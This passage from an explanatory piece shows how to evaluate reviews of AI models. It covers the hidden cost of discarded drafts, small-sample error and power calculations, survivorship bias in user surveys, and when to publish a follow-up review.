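| Extra minutes to write a discarded reply herself | 40 | 40 |
| Average minutes per finished reply | 16 | 18 |

The new model saves her four minutes on three complaints out of four, so it feels faster most of the time. But discarded drafts add an average of ten minutes to each reply (0.25 × 40), compared with four for the old model. If she tries the new model on five complaints on launch day, there is about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that all five drafts will be good, and she might report that it was much faster.

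Her six weeks of work may still be too little to prove the difference. With 40 complaints per model, the variation in times from discarded drafts alone would make the margin of error on the difference about 6.5 minutes either way. She would need about 870 complaints per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two minutes. If the new model turns out to be several minutes slower, she can at least rule out the five-minute saving she predicted. If she can't find a difference after 80 complaints, she has little reason to pay more for either model.

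A reviewer can't randomize use of the model after the embargo ends, but can publish a prediction and check it later. The follow-up should count everyone who tried the model at launch, including those who stopped using it. Suppose 20 people on a team try a new model and 15 drop it within a week. If four of the remaining five love it, a survey of current users would show 80% approval, though only 20% of those who tried it were won over. METR had the same selection problem, except that here it makes the model look better.

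Six weeks is a reasonable wait before a follow-up review because users have time to change their prompts and the model is usually still current. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than 11 weeks, so a review that waited three months would have arrived too late for most buyers. The reviewer should also rerun a few saved prompts to see whether the product has changed. If the answers are much better than at launch, a verdict that was right then may be wrong for someone subscribing today.
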